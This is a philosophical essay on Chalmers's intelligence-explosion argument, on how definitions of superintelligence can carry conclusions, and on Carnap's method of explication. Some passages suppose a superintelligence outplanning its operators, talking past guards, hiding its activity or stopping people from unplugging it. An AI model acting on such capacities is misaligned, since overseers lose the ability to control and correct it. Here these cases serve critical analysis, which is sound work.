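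The two definitions can also differ on whether a faster program is more intelligent. If engineers move a program to a computer that is ten times as fast, it will achieve more of its goals before a deadline, but it will need just as many computing steps for each one. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, though in his 2012 reply to commentators he agreed with Hutter that the boundary isn't easy to draw. He was content to leave which improvements count as gains in intelligence "as a matter for stipulation". So people who define intelligence by function don't agree on a function, but the argument from G and H doesn't require them to.

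### G, H and the two premises

Chalmers notes that many psychologists believe in a general factor of intelligence, *g*, that correlates with many mental abilities in people. Others deny that it exists, and even if it does exist in people, the correlations may not hold in machines. To avoid these objections, he relies only on cognitive capacities, which are specific abilities that people can compare between systems. His examples of the capacities G and H are programming ability and a particular kind of reasoning, both defined by what a system can do.

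He then states the argument formally, defining a parameter as a function that gives each cognitive system a positive number. A parameter *measures* a capacity if it gives a higher number to one system than to another exactly when the first has more of the capacity.

Each parameter G has a counterpart, G′, that measures the ability to create systems with G. G′(x) is the highest value of G that any system built by x could have. If G is programming ability, a software company's G′ is the programming ability of the best programmer, human or artificial, that the company could produce.

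Two relations connect the parameters. G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever a system *a* has more G than a system *b*,

H(a) / H(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

So if *a* has one and a half times as much G as *b*, it has at least one and a half times as much H. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. This is a much weaker condition. Suppose H rises by one point each time G rises tenfold. H grows much more slowly than G, but it still exceeds any given level once G is high enough.

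G is *self-amplifying*, relative to us, if we can build a system with more G than we have and if G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from us. These are the systems in any chain that starts with us and in which each system builds one with more G than its own. The premises are then:

- G is self-amplifying, relative to us.
- G loosely tracks H, downstream from us.

Four steps lead to the conclusion that, absent defeaters, there will be systems with far more than human levels of both G and H.

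1. Let AI₀ be us. We can build a system AI₁ with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. AI₁ has δ times as much G as we do, so by strict tracking it has at least δ times as much G′.
3. We were able to build AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). Therefore G′(AI₁) is at least δ × G(AI₁), and AI₁ can build a system AI₂ with at least δ times its own G.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system, so after *n* generations G is at least δⁿ times our level. This passes any limit, and by loose tracking H does too.

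The argument is valid and doesn't use the word "intelligence". It refers to particular abilities instead, so the objection that "intelligence" names no single property doesn't apply to it.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Strict tracking between G and G′ means that the ratio G′/G, which measures the lead of a system's best creation over the system itself, never falls as G rises. This is a more exact form of the proportionality thesis, and it is a strong claim about engineering. No definition can settle whether any real ability satisfies it.

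### What the premises can do without

Chalmers lists several ways to weaken the assumptions. The correlations don't have to hold in every possible machine, only among systems of some type, which he calls φ, that can build better systems of the same type. So a critic who finds one kind of machine that programs brilliantly but reasons badly hasn't refuted the argument. But a defender then needs to give some account of what φ might be.

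G can also lead to H indirectly, through H′, the ability to create systems with H. Chalmers's example is happiness. We wouldn't expect better designers to be happier, but they might be better at designing happy systems if they chose to. Similarly, a machine that excels at programming but has no medical knowledge might write a program that excels at medicine.

He also allows G and H to amplify each other, so that only high values of both lead to much higher values of each. This fits the view that building better AI takes several abilities, such as programming and the judgment to choose good experiments.

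Finally, the growth only has to last long enough to reach a level far beyond human. If that means a hundredfold increase in G, strict tracking has to last for log_δ 100 generations, the number of times one must multiply by δ to reach 100. If a large enough increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, strict tracking has to last for log_δ 1000 generations. Physical limits on computation are an objection only if they stop the growth before then.

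### Ten per cent a generation

The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates, of how much depends on strict tracking. Suppose G is 1 at the human level and each generation multiplies it by 1.1. G then passes 100 after forty-nine generations and 1,000 after only twenty-four more.

The formal conclusion includes no dates. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year if each lasted a week, and 245 years if each lasted five years. Chalmers argues elsewhere in the paper that the later steps would be quick because the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains.

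Now suppose that the gains shrink. The first generation gains 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Then

G = 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

After three generations G is about 1.18, and it never passes about 1.21, however many more follow. Every machine in the series builds a better one, so Good's observation that better designers make better designs remains true throughout, but there is no explosion. G′/G has fallen from 1.1 to 1.05 and then to 1.025, so strict tracking fails.

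The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar objection to the original argument. He pointed out that a series of increases may reach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because they require each system to be more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but as Chalmers concedes, McDermott can accept the definitions and still deny that a long series of such systems will ever exist.

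Unlimited growth doesn't require strict tracking. If the first generation gained 10 per cent, and later generations gained a half, a third, a quarter and so on of that first gain, G would eventually pass any level. But a hundredfold increase would take about sixty billion billion generations. For a noticeable explosion, the gains have to remain fairly steady for as long as the growth is supposed to last.

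### How the choice of scale comes back

Chalmers's definition of measuring a capacity requires only that a parameter put systems in the right order, but his definition of strict tracking compares ratios. Many scales can put things in the same order but still give quite different ratios. A day at 20 °C has twice the Celsius temperature of a day at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the two are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Neither ratio is the right one, because neither scale has its zero at the point where there is no heat.

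The systems in the series that grows by 10 per cent a generation could be scored by G/(1+G) instead of G. A system with more G would still get a higher score, so by Chalmers's definition both scales measure the same capacity. The table compares the two scales and includes the series with shrinking gains for contrast.

| Generation | Steady gains, scored by G | The same machines, scored by G/(1+G) | Shrinking gains, scored by G |
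|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.524 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 0.661 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 0.915 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 0.991 | 1.21 |

On the new scale the score can never reach 1, so no machine can score twice as high as a human. The first generation improves on its creator by 4.8 per cent, but by the forty-ninth the improvement is only about 0.1 per cent. Although the machines are the same, strict tracking fails and the explosion disappears.

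The trick also works the other way round. In the series with shrinking gains, G approaches a ceiling of about 1.2137. Suppose someone scores each machine by 1 divided by its distance from that ceiling. The order is unchanged, but the score nearly doubles with each generation, and the factor rises towards 2, so strict tracking holds along the series. After seven generations the score is more than a hundred times its starting value, even though the machines are only about a fifth better than the humans who started the series.

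The premise that G is self-amplifying is neither true nor false until someone chooses a scale for measuring G, and a defender or critic can choose a scale that gives the answer they want. This definitional worry concerns the measure rather than the word "intelligence". The same problem led Chalmers to restrict his original argument to measures that agree with intuition. In the formal section, he adds that one might also want degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense".

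An appeal to intuition has some force in the original argument. The logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord objected in 2012 that a machine can never build another machine that belongs to a more powerful class of computers, and he treated these classes as levels of intelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fit into a single class, so Bringsjord's levels have too little to do with intelligence as people ordinarily conceive it. But G and H were introduced to avoid relying on the ordinary conception, so someone who uses them in its place can't appeal to it to choose a scale.

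A better remedy is to choose an H with its own units. Suppose H is the number of working programs, built to customers' specifications, that a system finishes in a week. This number has a true zero, and a system that finishes 10,000 has finished a hundred times as many as one that finishes 100. A critic can take the logarithm of H, but that doesn't change how many programs the customers have. Hours of skilled work saved would also work as a measure.

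With such an H, the scale for G matters much less. Loose tracking depends only on the order in which G ranks systems, so "G above 100" picks out the same machines as "score above 0.990" on the bounded scale. If H passes 10,000 programs a week for all of them, it does so on either scale. Choosing a scale that gives higher scores doesn't help a defender either. Suppose the machines with shrinking gains finish 100 programs a week for each unit of G. They start at 100 programs a week and never pass 122, however high they score on a scale based on distance from the ceiling. No score guarantees 200 programs a week, so the premise about H is false and the explosion doesn't follow.

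Programming ability can have units too, for example the number of standard programming jobs a system completes in an hour. The premise about G then becomes the testable claim that if one system completes twice as many jobs as another, the best system the first can build will complete at least twice as many as the best system the second can build.

Even with units, someone has to decide which jobs to count, and a machine that finishes a million trivial ones may be no use for a hard one. A percentage score on an exam is a poor measure here because it stops at 100. Hours saved are also capped if the list of jobs is fixed, since nobody can save more hours than the jobs used to take. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred and so will distort what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something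 people care about. This is a good defence of counting programs or cures, but it helps less with wisdom, which Chalmers suspects may not rise much with intelligence. Nobody has a unit for wisdom, so a prediction that it will explode is still open to the objection about scales.

### The obstacles that remain

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and he names an obstacle for each part of the sum.

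Chalmers considers three structural obstacles that would prevent any interesting ability from being self-amplifying. First, humans might already be near the upper limit of what is possible, though he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive there. Second, the limit might be far above us, but we may be unable to take the first step towards it. He replies that we can probably emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them. Third, the returns might diminish, as in the series that stops at 1.21. He regards this as perhaps the most serious of the three.

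Chalmers is optimistic about returns because small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs "nothing of importance". The example is weak evidence because nobody has measured the gap between Turing and other people in units comparable to the gap between a computer and nothing, and because Turing built on the work of other mathematicians. Even if the example is sound, it covers one step, and the argument needs dozens. Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence hardly improved, vastly faster machines would have many of the same effects, since one of them might do in a second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

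A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks found a good test for the premise about G. Suppose we teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". The reasoning has the same form as Good's, and one can run the four steps above with teaching ability as G. Yet nobody expects this to happen. As Chalmers says, a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better, and human brains can only learn so much. He suggests that AI design may differ from teaching in these respects. It may, since engineers can change a machine's hardware while a teacher can't change a pupil's brain, but the argument's valid form doesn't support that claim. He also expressed mild disappointment that none of the twenty-six contributions to a journal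 symposium on his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

Correlation obstacles arise if G explodes but few other abilities increase with it. Machines might become extremely good at programming and remain mediocre at science, war and diplomacy. Chalmers calls the extent of these correlations "a substantive open question", though he expects design ability to correlate at least with the ability to create systems that are good at other things. The effects on the world would depend greatly on which abilities increase, and anyone who says only that "intelligence" will explode leaves that unspecified.

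Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters of the original argument, such as wars and bans. Energy or money could also run short, as resources do in most feedback loops in nature. The machines might decline to build successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they judged that successors would be against their interests. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. None of these obstacles depends on what "intelligence" means.

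Hutter complained in 2012 that Chalmers avoids the question of what intelligence is. Chalmers did so on purpose, and it isn't a fault, since the derivation from G and H reaches his conclusion without an answer. But Hutter also wanted to know what it would mean for intelligence to explode, and that complaint is fair because G and H are placeholders. A person who accepts the whole derivation still doesn't know whether to expect better programs, medicines or weapons until someone names the abilities that G and H stand for and gives evidence that they behave as the premises require.

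## The case that capability thresholds assume what they should prove

Suppose a defender lets Chalmers's placeholders, G and H, stand for every ability that people care about. A machine then counts as superintelligent once it greatly exceeds people at all of them. This is a capability threshold, a level of performance at which a term applies to a system. The abilities include strategy, persuasion and deception, so a superintelligence could outplan its operators, talk its way past its guards and hide what it was doing. This conclusion follows from the definition, so nobody has to study a machine to reach it.

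Critics think this is too easy. If someone defines a master burglar as a person who can open any lock, it follows that a master burglar could open the local bank's vault. The inference is valid, but it gives the bank no information about its vault, because if the lock is good enough, there are no master burglars.

Bostrom comes close to this in *Superintelligence*. He lists six "superpowers" that a machine might have, among them strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, and says that a full superintelligence would have all six. This follows from his definition of superintelligence, so it gives no reason to believe that a machine could manipulate people much better than people do. Bostrom also argues that a machine good enough at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other superpowers, which is a claim about machines that doesn't follow from the definition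 and could be false.

### Persuasive definitions

The philosopher C. L. Stevenson described a related move in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). A persuasive definition changes what a word describes while keeping its emotional or practical force. In one of his examples, people admire those they call "cultured", meaning widely read and knowledgeable about the arts. Then someone who cares more about imaginative sensitivity announces that it is "true" culture. If the others accept this, they start admiring different people, although nobody has given them a reason to.

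"Intelligence" can be treated the same way. People use the word as praise and associate it with scientists and chess champions. If a theorist defines it as the ability to achieve goals, it also covers a con artist's skill at winning trust and a general's skill at winning wars, but the old associations remain and can mislead people. Someone who hears that a machine is vastly more intelligent than people may conclude that it could win a war or that it would be too wise to start one.

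*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) quotes an earlier definition by Bostrom that lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence is much smarter than the best human brains. By that definition, a superintelligence cannot be foolish. But a machine could still be excellent at everything except wisdom, and it would do just as much damage whether or not people called it a superintelligence.

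Yudkowsky, a leading defender of the argument for superintelligence, wrote one of the best-known warnings against this way of arguing. His essay *Arguing “By Definition”* (2008) opens with the argument that a plucked chicken has two legs and no feathers and is "therefore, by definition" a human. He observes that the traits people cite from a dictionary are usually easy to see, so they are rarely what the dispute is about. People say that atheism is a religion by definition, but nobody needs to say this about Hinduism, which obviously is one. After informally tracking the phrase for thirteen years, Yudkowsky concluded that "by definition" was among the most alarming signs of a flawed argument outside mathematics, though he had seen some correct uses.

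His warning applies to his own side. In his piece on IEET's website, Pigliucci suggested that people could deal with a dangerous AI++ by unplugging the computers it ran on. A defender might answer that a superintelligence would by definition have thought of that. Even if it had, it might be unable to stop them, just as a prisoner who knows when the guards will lock the door still can't get out. Whether a machine could stop people from unplugging it depends on what it is connected to, how many copies of it exist and whom it can persuade. A defender can include these conditions in the definition, but then nobody can call a machine superintelligent until they have checked that people would fail to unplug it.

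### Hanson's betterness explosion

The economist Robin Hanson made this charge through parody in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. Everyone wants things to be better, he wrote, but people struggle to improve anything by much. He imagined someone discovering the basics of a general theory of betterness. They could use it to make themselves better, particularly at working out theories of betterness. After a few rounds they could make better investments, win elections or raise a better army, and they might soon rule the world, so it would be very important that they were a nice person.

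Hanson sees little reason to expect a useful general theory of "betterness". The word mostly reflects what people want, so it need not correspond to anything that someone could discover and exploit. He thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion make the mistake of expecting such a theory for "intelligence", a word that covers many kinds of mental success.

Hanson's parody is a useful test because other terms can be substituted into it. The story is no longer silly if the term is "programming ability", since a program that is good at writing programs might help write a better one, and engineers can find out whether it does. It is silly again with "the ability to succeed at whatever one tries", which describes results and gives engineers nothing to work on. The parody therefore counts against a defender who treats success at everything as a single quantity that engineers could increase.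 It is a much weaker objection to Chalmers's argument from G and H, provided that G is an ability like programming.

### What follows from Good's definition

Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any man does, since design is an intellectual activity. But it does not imply that the machine can design a machine better than itself, which an intelligence explosion requires.

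Chalmers's reading of Good is meant to connect the two, because people designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are. However, Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", whereas large teams design advanced AI systems, building on the work of earlier teams. A machine could be a better designer than any single engineer in a company and still be unable to match what the company's engineers achieved together, just as the best footballer in the world would lose alone against eleven ordinary professionals.

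A better designer may also just be a faster or more careful one. A robot might assemble bicycles more quickly and with fewer faults than any mechanic without being able to design a better one. A machine might repeat the work that produced it in only a week, yet never find a design better than its own.

A defender can close the gap by redefining surpassing people at design as being able to design better machines than people can design together. A machine that people designed and that meets this definition can design a machine better than itself. But a machine can meet the definition only if a better design exists and the machine can find it. A critic who doubts that such a design exists will now accept the inference but deny that anyone will ever build an ultraintelligent machine.

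Chalmers carefully separates definitional claims from substantive ones. His argument that each system in his series will create a more intelligent one relies on three claims. He labels two of them definitional, namely that each system is more intelligent than the system that created it, and that, absent defeaters, a system will use whatever capacity it has to create intelligent systems. He labels the third "substantive"; this is the proportionality thesis, which links gains in intelligence to gains in design ability.

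In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the prediction of an intelligence explosion depends on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions", and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not adequately defended them. This dispute is about how fast machines could improve, and it would continue even if all three agreed on every definition.

### Stronger definitions and less likely machines

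A demanding definition makes it easier to show what a superintelligence would do, but harder to show that one will exist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a machine would need five abilities to overpower its builders: planning, persuasion, hacking, scientific research and the ability to run a large organization. Suppose also that the most advanced machine of some future year has an 80 per cent chance of having each ability at the required level.

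Someone who defines superintelligence by research alone can say that this machine has an 80 per cent chance of being superintelligent, but can't conclude that it could overpower anyone. Someone who requires all five abilities can draw that conclusion. But if the abilities are independent of one another, the chance that the machine has all five is only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

The abilities may not be independent, and the answer changes a great deal with how they are related.

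| How the abilities are related | Chance of each ability | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| The machine always lacks exactly one of them | 80% | 0% |
| They are independent | 80% | 33% |
| There is a 50% chance of a breakthrough that brings all five; without it, each has an independent 60% chance | 80% | 54% |
| They come together or not at all | 80% | 80% |

The top row is an extreme case of the trade-offs that Kelly expects. Mental abilities tend to go together in people, but that is weak evidence about machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's description of narrow AI as matching or beating people at particular functions, often at far greater speed. Such systems have one ability at a very high level and lack most of the others. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that there is no good reason to assume that a machine's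 fluency with language will bring social skills or scientific creativity without a theory that explains why it would.

Recent systems are some evidence on the other side. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, criticize the whole idea of AGI, but they accept that a single current model can perform plausibly in a wide range of contexts. One method of training has therefore produced many abilities at once. Plausible performance is far below the level the example requires, so this doesn't justify the bottom row. But it suggests that 33 per cent would be too low if each ability had an 80 per cent chance.

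The most demanding definition would be "a machine that could overpower us". Under that definition, a superintelligence could certainly overpower us, but the chance that one will exist is the same chance people wanted to know to begin with. A definition can only divide the doubt between the claim that a superintelligence will exist and the claim about what it could do, without reducing the total. Someone who combines the 80 per cent from the research definition with the certainty from the five-ability definition will think there is an 80 per cent chance of a machine that could overpower people, when the assumption of independence supports only 33 per cent.

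People make the same mistake about benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* discusses a proposal to speed up AI development, despite the energy it uses, on the grounds that superintelligence would then solve climate change. A machine with the greatest possible intelligence might well find a solution if there is one. But nobody knows how to build such a machine, and according to the paper, its answer could come too late. Faster development would add emissions whether or not a solution arrived.

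### Conditional arguments

Defenders have a good reply to much of this. An argument about what would happen if a certain machine existed can describe that machine in any way. Engineers can work out what a thousand-year flood would do to a bridge without predicting a flood. A term stipulated for this purpose also does not have to meet the conditions that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one. Defenders need a separate argument that the machine will exist only if they claim that it will.

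*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, uses definitions in this way. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain, and "supercooperative" if the average output of a firm staffed only by AI grows without bound as the firm grows. An AI is "superintelligent" if it dominates every human and every weighted average of humans. The paper then works out how wages and industry structure change as AI improves.

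The definition of "supercooperative" refers to unlimited growth in output, so it has an economic consequence built into it. This isn't a problem, because the definition doesn't imply that anyone will build such an AI. The paper could have called the three categories A, B and C and reached the same results.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) asks whether a superintelligent authority could meet the requirements that people normally place on those who govern them. It assumes a "radical capability asymmetry" between the machine and the people, and concludes that the authority would fail several of the requirements. The paper presents this as an assumption rather than a prediction, and says that surveys of AI researchers show only that many of them take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. Critics could still object that the conclusion is close to the assumption.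 If a radical asymmetry means that people can't follow what the machine is doing, it is no surprise that they can't hold it to account.

A separate argument for existence can also become empty if its author allows too many exceptions. Pigliucci accused Chalmers of this after Chalmers said in a talk that AI++ would arrive "absent defeaters". Asked what defeaters were, Chalmers answered, by Pigliucci's account, that they were pretty much anything that humans or nature could throw at the development of AI. Pigliucci objected that the argument then amounts to claiming that something is true unless something proves it isn't.

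This may be a fair criticism of the talk, but the published paper avoids it by counting only what stops systems from using a capacity they have, not everything that would prevent a singularity. His argument would still hold if a war destroyed every chip factory, but not if researchers showed that no machine could design anything better than itself.

Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line between circumstances that prevent a system from using a capacity and circumstances that mean it never had the capacity is blurry, and that resource limits could fall on either side. He says this won't matter much for his purposes, but it could. Suppose each generation of AI needs ten times as much electricity to design as the last, and after three generations the world doesn't have enough to design a fourth. If the shortage counts as a defeater, Chalmers's argument is unaffected, but if it shows that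 the third generation lacked the capacity to build a fourth, one of his premises is false. His 2012 reply lists resource limitations among the defeaters, but classifying more limits this way makes his conclusion less informative about what will happen.

### Capability and power

Even if a machine passed a very high capability threshold, someone would still have to show that it could achieve its goals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. They argue that power is what matters for predicting AI's effects. Human brains have changed little since prehistoric times, but modern humans can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, people can let AI systems become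 more capable without giving them control. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", a phrase that *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) quotes in disputing their essay.

*The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint. It argues that researchers who talk about superintelligence are really describing ordinary intelligence with better resources and faster execution. This distinction might affect where people look for safeguards, since someone has to supply the equipment. But a "super-equipped" machine could do everything researchers fear from a superintelligent one, so the new name is no reason to fear it less.

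Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction does expose a fault in definitions that count power as one of the machine's abilities. A defender can avoid this fault. *The Power of Intelligence*, another forum post, does so by defining a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing resources, within the laws of physics. This definition leaves open how much power such a thing would have, which the post then examines.

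Persuasion is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it is both a capability and a kind of power. A machine that can get people to do things can change its environment through them, and it can talk to the people whose job is to withhold control from it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a prediction. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of their essay, they doubt that AI will become meaningfully better than people at mass persuasion or geopolitical forecasting. Experiments could show that they are wrong, and then the distinction between capability and power would offer much less protection.

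Critics have a stronger point when they ask whom the machine is competing against. A machine that far exceeds unaided people may not exceed people helped by slightly weaker machines. Chalmers sets his human baseline at the standards of the time when he was writing. He also counts people with brain implants or "technologically extended minds" as artificial systems, so sufficiently intelligent ones would be AI+. Under these definitions, AI+ might arrive in the form of people with very good tools, and the warning that AI+ would outmaneuver us would not apply to them. "It would outmaneuver us" follows from the definition only if the machine has to exceed people with whatever help they have at the time. A machine is less likely to reach that higher threshold.

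The critics' own label has a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, although both transformed society. Most people find the word "normal" reassuring, and they may stay reassured after learning that it covers changes that large. This is very close to what Stevenson described.

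*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, objects that Narayanan himself seemed to describe, in an interview, a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the word "normal" may have misled some readers, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They had wanted the title to present an alternative to the superintelligence view.

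### Companies and governments

Companies now use terms such as AGI in contracts and advertising. Fletcher and Khan call AI companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" because each one directs attention to what suits the company. They cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. A great deal of money depended on this definition, since Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. A machine could do every job in the world and still fail this test if competitors had driven prices down. Fletcher and Khan add that such a threshold may also give companies a reason to delay announcing AGI and to stay vague about what their systems can do.

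*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites Meta's June 2025 announcement of a laboratory to pursue "superintelligence" as an example of the industry's ambitions. The next month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" that would help everyone to reach their goals, make things and be better friends. A very good assistant could do all of this without exceeding people in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires. Critics say that definition contains too much, but Meta's phrase has the opposite fault, because it applies the same word to much less capable systems. If Meta delivers what the letter describes, that will not show that a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense exists.

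Microsoft defines "humanist superintelligence" as AI that goes far beyond human performance and is, in the words Fletcher and Khan quote, "in service of people". This definition covers the machine's goals as well as its abilities. A machine that far exceeded people but didn't serve them would not qualify, so by definition no humanist superintelligence can turn against humanity. As with the master burglar, the definition doesn't show that a humanist superintelligence will exist. Microsoft would have to show that it can build one, and that its engineers could tell it apart from a machine that only appeared to serve people.

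On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies can carry out the accord by setting these up for their existing systems, without deciding what would count as superintelligence. The term in its title makes the accord sound more momentous, but the accord is legally unenforceable, so no court will have to interpret the term. If a binding law applied only to superintelligent systems, the companies would have a reason to argue for a high threshold.

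## When changing a term's meaning is legitimate

Meta and Microsoft each gave "superintelligence" a meaning that suited them, but people also change the meaning of words for good reasons. Zoologists narrowed the meaning of "fish" to exclude whales, and hardly anyone thinks this was dishonest. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this example to explain explication, his term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact and more useful one.

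Carnap (1950), in *O explikaci*, a Czech translation of the first chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*, denies that zoologists refuted an old belief that whales are fish. People had used "fish" to mean roughly an animal that lives in water, so they were right to apply it to whales. The zoologists changed a rule of language because of what they had discovered about animals.

Carnap calls zoologists' new concept of fish *piscis*, and points out that they could have defined an equally exact concept that still included whales and seals. But cold-blooded vertebrates with gills share many properties, while animals that live in water have little else in common, so zoologists can make more generalizations about *piscis*.

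### Carnap's four conditions

Carnap sets four conditions for a good replacement.

1. It is similar to the old concept, so that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. Considerable differences are allowed.
2. It is exact, with rules of use explicit enough to give it a place in a well-constructed system of concepts.
3. It is fruitful, meaning that it helps people to state general truths, such as empirical laws or theorems of logic.
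4. It is as simple as the other three conditions allow.

Each condition is a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap did not offer the list as complete or as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether a replacement is *correct*. The old concept is too inexact to settle the question, so people can only ask how satisfactory the new one is. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, concludes that one concept can have several adequate replacements, depending on the theory they are for. "That isn't what intelligence really is" is therefore a weak objection to someone who offers an explication. A critic needs to show that the new concept is too unlike the old one for its purpose, or that it fails another of the conditions.

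Before replacing a concept, a person has to make clear which use of the word they mean. In Carnap's example, someone first explains that by "salt" they mean the household substance, not the wider class of salts in chemistry, and then proposes "sodium chloride" as the exact replacement. He complained that philosophers ask "What is life?" or "What is justice?" and begin to answer before they have done this. People who ask "What is intelligence?" often do the same. They might be asking whether a machine could run a company or whether it has thoughts, which are different questions.

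### From "warm" to temperature

Carnap's other main example is warmth. People first sorted things into warm and cold. They also called some things warmer than others, and scientists eventually gave each thing a number, its temperature. Carnap lists IQ among such numerical concepts.

The new concept doesn't always agree with the old one. On a winter morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench beside it because metal draws heat from the hand faster, but a thermometer shows the same temperature for both. Scientists accept this disagreement because temperature lets them state laws about melting, boiling and the pressure of gases.

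Carnap thought that psychologists and social scientists often overlooked the middle stage, comparison. When they had no way to assign numbers, they sorted things into classes, although comparisons would have told them more. Some comparisons are easier to test than others. An examiner can find out whether Peter knows more physics than Jacob, but it is hard to say whether Peter knows physics better than Jacob knows history. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a machine with people within each field, so apart from the word "greatly", it needs only the easier kind of comparison.

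### Tests and theories

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. Surveyors measure a field with rods, while astronomers use light to measure the distance to a star, so in his view they have, strictly speaking, two concepts of length. This view, called operationalism, implies that each intelligence test defines its own kind of intelligence, and that "superintelligence" means nothing until someone specifies a test.

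This goes too far. If a mercury thermometer and an electrical one defined different concepts, neither could ever be wrong, because each would be right about its own. Similarly, if an AI model got full marks in an exam because its training data included the answers, most people would say the exam overestimated its ability, but an operationalist who defined the ability by that exam couldn't say so.

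In *Fundamentals of Concept Formation in Empirical Science* (1952), the philosopher Carl Hempel required a scientific concept to have both empirical import, meaning that it applies to things people can observe, and theoretical import, meaning that it figures in laws or theories. He invented a concept that meets only the first requirement, a person's "hage", which is their height in millimetres multiplied by their age in years. The test for hage is exact, since everyone who measures carefully will get the same number, but the concept is useless because no known law connects that number with anything else about the person.

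A machine's exam score could be as precise as a person's "hage" (their height multiplied by their age) and just as uninformative. IQ scores are more informative because they predict, to some extent, how well people do at school and work. Anyone who proposes a measure of machine intelligence has to show that it predicts something too.

A theory can also help researchers choose a scale, which the argument from G and H requires them to do. Physicists found that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container falls steadily as the gas cools, and would reach zero at about −273 °C. A temperature scale that starts there simplifies the gas laws and gives ratios of temperatures a physical meaning. Researchers might similarly one day find laws of machine design that favour one scale for G.

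### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought Carnap's method failed to solve the problems philosophers care about. In 1963 he wrote that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". He thought that if people are puzzled about knowledge, a more exact concept that they weren't asking about doesn't help them.

Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the imprecision of ordinary language. If a puzzle disappears when it is stated more precisely, it was never a real problem. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority. Scientists gradually made their language more precise, so no sharp line separates it from everyday speech.

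His own work on confirmation supports the first part of this reply. Suppose a test result raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. It is unclear whether the result "confirms" the diagnosis, because the word has two senses. If H is the diagnosis and E is the result, then E confirms H in the incremental sense when

P(H | E) > P(H),

so that the result makes the diagnosis more likely than it was. E confirms H in the absolute sense when P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 90 per cent. This result confirms the diagnosis in the incremental sense only.

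Hempel showed in 1945 that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap pointed out that some of these principles are about incremental confirmation and others about absolute confirmation, so the absurd conclusion doesn't follow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Carnap admitted that he had not kept the two senses apart everywhere in the first edition of his book. The distinction is also useful in arguments about AI, since an impressive new model might make superintelligence more likely without making it likely.

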